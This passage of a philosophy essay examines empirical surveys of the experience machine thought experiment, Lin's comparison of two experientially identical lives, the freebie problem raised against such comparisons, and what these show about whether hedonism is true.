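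Rowland objects that the students who chose the machine may not be hedonists either. They may think reality is good for people in itself, but that a large gain in pleasure is better. Rowland calls this view "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism" and illustrates it with a life spent alone, in constant pain, achieving nothing. You could believe contact with reality is good for you and still think you would be better off in the machine than in that life.

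If Rowland is right, the near-even split could come from a group with no hedonists. Everyone might value both pleasure and reality, and the two halves might disagree only about how much reality matters.

Rowland also finds support for this view in De Brigard's results, because far more people chose the machine over prison than over wealth in Monaco. This support seems weaker, since the gap suggests that people care about pleasure, as hedonists also believe. Those who chose Monaco may have done so because it sounded fun rather than because it was real.

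Stevenson (2018) generalises the point in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, and argues that people who answer these questions are calculating what they would gain and lose with each option, rather than reporting an intuition about what is valuable. This helps to explain why their answers diverge, since two people can value the same things and still choose differently because they weigh them differently.

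This reading seems worse for hedonists than for their critics. If people choose the machine by calculation, their choice doesn't show that only pleasure counts. But someone who gives up a lot of pleasure for reality must have given reality some value, unless they were also weighing an irrelevant factor such as the risk of a breakdown.

### Two lives that feel the same

To remove the difference in pleasure, Rowland gave 81 people on Mechanical Turk a version of Stranger NSQ in which Boris has had half of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine and half in reality. Participants read more than once that he will be equally happy whichever life he chooses.

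Seventy-three of the 81 respondents (90%) said that Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or expected life in the machine to be safer or more pleasant. The remaining person deliberately chose the machine without expecting either advantage.

Rowland changed other wording too, dropping the rollercoaster ride, calling machines "extraordinarily safe" and adding a promise that Boris's machine would not malfunction. Readers were told that their own plans, relationships and achievements had felt real while they were inside a machine. Boris also had to choose, because he would not go on living if he picked neither life.

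The participants were different as well, so comparing the two surveys doesn't isolate the effect of equal pleasure. Still, most of the new wording should make the machine more appealing, yet support for it fell from 54.5% to 10%. The obvious reason is that the machine no longer offered more pleasure. A hedonist would expect support to fall, but perhaps only to about 50%, since two equally pleasant lives are equally good according to hedonism.

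Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, had already proposed comparing two lives that feel the same by asking directly how good they are, instead of asking what we value or whether we would plug in. In Lin's case, which Buscicchi (2021) quotes in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, Adam lives a good life in the real world, of a kind available to people in Western countries. Bill spends his whole life in an experience machine and has exactly the same experiences as Adam.

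Lin takes care that nobody misses Bill. His mother, the only person who knew about the pregnancy, died giving birth to him, and a robot plugged him in immediately afterwards. The machine runs without human help. The argument then needs only two premises:

1. Adam's life is better for him than Bill's life is for Bill.
2. If hedonism is true, Adam's life is not better for him than Bill's is for Bill.

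It follows that hedonism is false. Neither man moves from one life to the other, so Lin thinks status quo bias doesn't affect the comparison. Hedonists will reject the first premise, but Lin points out that this alone doesn't make the argument circular, because anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject a premise.

Lin's own conclusion is moderate. The experience machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism, but it doesn't decisively refute it.

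Moral considerations may distract readers in such comparisons. Buscicchi reports that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think people prefer the real life partly because it contributes to the world. Lin finds this explanation unreasonable. Bill's strange birth means that nobody suffers from his absence, but Adam presumably still does some good for others and Bill does none. A reader could count that in Adam's favor without noticing that it has nothing to do with how good Adam's life is for him.

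### The missing third answer

Rowland's participants had to choose between the machine and reality and could not answer that it makes no difference, which is what a hedonist should say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this omission severely undermines the study.

Rowland answers this with the explanations that participants wrote. Only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself. Rowland adds that people who saw no difference should have ticked the two boxes about equally often.

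The written explanations are fairly good evidence. The claim about ticking is less convincing, because people who are indifferent don't necessarily choose at random. Many might tick "the real life" because it sounds more respectable. Adding a third box would have been the best solution. Stevenson makes a similar complaint about the surveys by De Brigard and Weijers, which also didn't let people say they didn't know, or how sure they were.

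Buscicchi's encyclopedia article doesn't mention Rowland's answer, though Buscicchi discusses it in the thesis. The article's support for Weijers shouldn't count as an independent opinion, because Weijers was one of Buscicchi's supervisors at the University of Waikato and the two wrote *Simulating Pleasure* with Nick Munn, another of the supervisors. These ties don't make the article's arguments any worse.

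### The freebie problem

Weijers and Nicholls (2018) gave a more fundamental reply in a seminar talk, *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*. They argue that comparisons like Lin's suffer from the "freebie problem". When two lives feel equally good and only one is real, choosing the real one gives up no pleasure. A person should therefore choose it if there is any chance that reality is good for them, even if they think it probably isn't.

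Suppose you are 95% sure that hedonism is true. Weijers and Nicholls give both lives 7 out of 10 for experiences, and give the real life 9 out of 10 for reality and the machine life 1. They don't combine the scores, but suppose that a point of reality, if it counts at all, is worth as much as a point of pleasure. Since you think there is a 5% chance that it counts, the expected values are:

- Real life: 7 + 0.05 × 9 = 7.45
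- Machine life: 7 + 0.05 × 1 = 7.05

The real life is the better choice, even though you are nearly certain that reality is worthless in itself. In Geist's general formula, the real life is worth x + (1 − p)y, where x is the value of the experiences, y is what reality would be worth if it counted, and p is the probability that only experiences count. This is never less than x as long as y isn't negative.

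The answer can change when choosing reality means giving up pleasure. In the example, reality adds only 0.4 points to the expected value, so you should switch to the machine as soon as its experiences score more than 7.4. If you were only 50% sure of hedonism, reality would add four points, and you should never switch because the machine's experiences would need to score more than 11 out of 10. Both people would choose reality if the experiences were equal, but only the more confident hedonist would switch for enough extra pleasure.

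Weijers and Nicholls therefore want thought experiments to make people choose between more pleasure and contact with reality, as Nozick's does. They say the amount of extra pleasure needed depends on how confident it is reasonable to be in a theory, and tentatively suggest 95% confidence.

The table shows what people with different values would choose if they accepted each story and had no bias. It assumes the hedonists aren't put off by the breaks in Nozick's scenario. The last row gives the survey results.

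| What the person values | Nozick's scenario | Stranger NSQ | Equal-experience comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure, with complete certainty | Machine | Machine | No preference |
| Probably only pleasure (95% sure) | Machine | Machine | Reality |
| Only reality | Reality | Reality | Reality |
| Both pleasure and reality | Depends on their weights | Depends on their weights | Reality |
| Share who chose reality | 84% (66 of 79) | 45% (35 of 77) | 90% (73 of 81) |

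The table shows both Rowland's objection and the freebie problem. In Stranger NSQ, someone who values both reality and good experiences can choose the machine, just as a hedonist would. In the equal-experience comparison, a hedonist with slight doubts chooses reality, as does someone who values it a great deal. We therefore can't tell from either choice how many people are hedonists.

The freebie problem makes choosing reality the rational decision in Rowland's survey, but Buscicchi doesn't claim that it explains why 90% of people made that choice. Most participants wrote in their explanations that reality matters in itself, which suggests that they weren't only playing it safe. People who were would probably have written that reality couldn't hurt.

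Participants may have made up these reasons afterwards, but Weijers can't easily dismiss them, because he relied on the same sort of evidence when he attributed many refusals of Nozick's machine to imaginative resistance.

### Choosing a life and judging it

The freebie problem is clearest when people have to choose. Lin instead asks for a judgment about which life is better, and the right judgment can differ from the right choice. If someone offers you either $70 or $70 plus a gift voucher that has almost certainly expired, you should take the offer with the voucher, since it costs nothing. But if asked whether that offer is worth more, you should say "probably not". Similarly, someone who is 95% sure of hedonism should choose Adam's life over Bill's, but should also say that the two lives are probably equally good.

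So the freebie problem doesn't refute Lin's argument as it stands. Weijers and Nicholls reply that choosing a life, preferring it and having a gut feeling that it is better are "effectively equivalent" in most cases. This psychological claim could be true. Buscicchi suggests that gut feelings favor more over less because ignoring a possible benefit takes conscious effort. If so, people may feel that Adam's life is better just because it contains everything in Bill's life plus something extra.

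But only some extras would have this effect. If Adam's front door were green and Bill's were blue, few people would think Adam had the better life. Weijers and Nicholls accept this, since they apply the freebie problem only to things that could plausibly be valuable. Nearly everyone seems to think reality could be valuable, and hedonists still have to explain why.

Weijers (2018) also argues, in *The freebie problem*, that these comparisons prove too much. If we accepted them, we would have to be pluralists about every question of value, always recognizing more than one basic good. Buscicchi applies this to the view that only getting what you want makes your life go well. Suppose two people get everything they want, but only one of them enjoys it. The life without enjoyment seems worse, so this view would be false too. Whatever list of goods a philosopher proposes, someone can add another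 plausible one and get the same result.

This is not obviously absurd. Many people would regard the joyless life as a good objection to the theory about getting what you want. The argument works better as a warning that choosing something as a free extra doesn't show how much it is worth. Buscicchi compares this to asking whether someone would rather have a house or the same house with health insurance. To find out how much they value the insurance, you would have to offer them a bigger house without it.

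Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, thinks that Nozick, too, was after a direct judgment. In his view, Nozick's question of whether you would plug in is only meant to help you see that plugging in wouldn't be best for someone. Bramble says most people agree when asked directly, even about a complete stranger, but Weijers's results for Boris don't support this claim.

### Rating the lives

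Weijers and Nicholls end their talk by proposing a study that asks for judgments but keeps the trade-off. Readers consider two people whose lives were very different from their own. One spent a whole life in a machine that worked perfectly, never found out, and had very positive experiences overall. The other spent a whole life in reality and had only slightly positive experiences overall. Readers rate from 1 to 10 how good each life was for the person who lived it.

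Scoring the two lives has some advantages over Stranger NSQ. Nobody has to leave a familiar life, and readers can score both lives equally without being given a box that invites them to avoid the question. The size of the gap between the scores would also provide information that a tick can't. A pair of lives that feel equally good would be worth adding, because the difference between their scores would indicate how much value readers think reality adds.

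Weijers and Nicholls say it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false unless the vast majority of acceptable responses rate the machine life higher. This is a much tougher standard for hedonism than the one Weijers used before, since critics making the original argument needed a vast majority to favor reality.

Stranger NSQ involves a similar trade-off, and its slight majority for the machine falls far short of the new standard. If that standard applied here, it would be reasonable to reject hedonism, whereas Weijers concluded that the result wasn't strong evidence either way. He could reply that Stranger NSQ is only relatively free of bias, or that a forced choice isn't a rating. Hedonism implies that the machine life is better, so widespread disagreement counts against it. But the standard still needs a defense, because it isn't clear why disagreement from a large minority should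 be enough to reject hedonism.

### What people believe and what is good for them

Even a perfect survey would only show what people believe is good for them, and those beliefs can be wrong. Stevenson credits Fred Feldman and Alex Barber with the point that if hedonism were true but we believed it was false, we would still refuse the machine. The students who chose the machine could be wrong too, so even a large majority for it wouldn't prove hedonism.

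Feldman goes further and doubts that Nozick was arguing about well-being at all in 1974. According to Bramble, Feldman notes that the passage never mentions well-being and mostly discusses what "matters to us". Bramble replies that the 1989 version asks about the very best life. There, Nozick says that we want contact with reality because it is important, and that it is important whether or not we want it.

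Bramble describes two ways hedonists have tried to explain how people could come to value reality if it isn't good in itself. Roger Crisp suggests that early humans who cared about honesty and real achievement were harder to deceive and better at hunting, so they survived and passed these attitudes on. Matthew Silverstein argues that wanting to stay in touch with reality tends to make people happy, and that desires that make people happy grow stronger over time. On either account, people would feel that Adam's life is better than Bill's even if hedonism were true.

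Bramble asks both which intuitions about well-being we could still trust. Hedonists need to trust at least the intuition that pleasure is good for us, and it might have a similar origin. Lin argues that Silverstein's account wouldn't support hedonism even if it were true. Evolution may have given us our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, but that doesn't make reproduction the only thing that is good for us. Similarly, we might have learned to care about reality because it brought us pleasure, even if pleasure isn't the only thing that is good for us.
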